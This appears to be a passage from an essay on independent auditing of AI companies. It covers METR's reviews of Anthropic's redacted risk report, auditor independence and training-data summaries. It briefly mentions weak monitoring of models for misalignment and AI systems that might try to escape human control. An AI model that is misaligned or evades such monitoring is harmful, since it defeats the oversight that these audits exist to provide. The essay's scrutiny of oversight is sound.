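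In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August edition for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

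The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

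The public statement may well have been true, but it gave readers little idea of how close the figure was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What the public still can't see

METR published that review on 5 November together with a longer study of Anthropic's research speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly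 what is missing, but according to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Heavy redaction can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of the November study. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing material was commercially sensitive, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy may justify not publishing something but does not prevent a company from showing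 it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Developers could address much of the trade-secret objection to fuller training-data summaries by giving a regulator the details that would help competitors and publishing the rest. The public would still have to trust the regulator, but could hold it to account through elections and courts, which the public can't do with auditors when a company invites them in.

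Anthropic has since offered METR better terms, announcing in October that a METR team would get access similar to that of its own employees. Dmytro Syzov, writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), reports that six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of its model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the November study, by contrast, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. The new terms should let METR publish more, although details of training data may be among the last things Anthropic agrees to release.

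This kind of audit is slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the November study occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. That is around 1,100 hours to answer one main question about one company, almost a third of the time needed to check all 80 training-data summaries in full.

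### Can companies choose their own auditors?

On 29 September 2026, leading AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, a signatory, says it is working with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The accord will do little to improve scrutiny of training unless the auditors can examine training data and publish what they find.

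Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they examine. Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the November study, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR has also received access to and free use of models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this is not enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time.

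METR's record is a partial answer, since it has repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. But a polite disagreement over a risk report is a mild test, and nobody knows whether METR would keep its access after reporting something that seriously threatened the company's business. Anthropic also had considerable control over the wording of some of METR's earlier work. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

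*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that shows how much the choice of auditor can matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal readings as legal. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories then polluted less.

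The result is a good reason for a regulator to assign auditors, pay them from a common fund and have others repeat part of their work, even though pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model and METR isn't a paid contractor that depends on repeat business. The AI Act already lets the AI Office appoint independent experts, and METR gives the office technical assistance.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies rarely make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could show to be true or false, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that many people can judge it. This is less of a problem for training data, because an auditor with access could determine whether a developer trained on its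 users' conversations or used a particular Common Crawl snapshot.

### A starting point or false reassurance?

A summary could help an auditor with inside access by giving it definite statements to check. METR could criticise "not yet by a factor of 2" because the phrase was specific enough to compare with Anthropic's private figures. An auditor could also check a developer's statement in a summary that it had not used customer data, but could not check Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a filter. Trial registers helped the COMPare team in the same way, by specifying which outcomes to look for.

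There is also some reason to fear that disclosures falsely reassure readers. Most of the author checklists that Blanco and colleagues examined didn't fully match the papers, and the public version of Anthropic's August report made the company's monitoring look stronger than the private version did. But neither case shows that readers became less vigilant because of what they read. The European Commission may have overlooked poor summaries while it pursued missing ones, but nobody outside the Commission can confirm this.

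Researchers could test whether a summary helps auditors or falsely reassures them. Egler's auditing agent cost about $1 per audit, so a team could run hundreds of audits on models with known faults, giving the agent no summary, an accurate one or one that left out the harmful dataset. If the agent found more faults with the accurate summary than with none, the summary would be a useful starting point. If it missed more faults with the incomplete summary than with none, that would be direct evidence of false reassurance, at least for an AI auditor.
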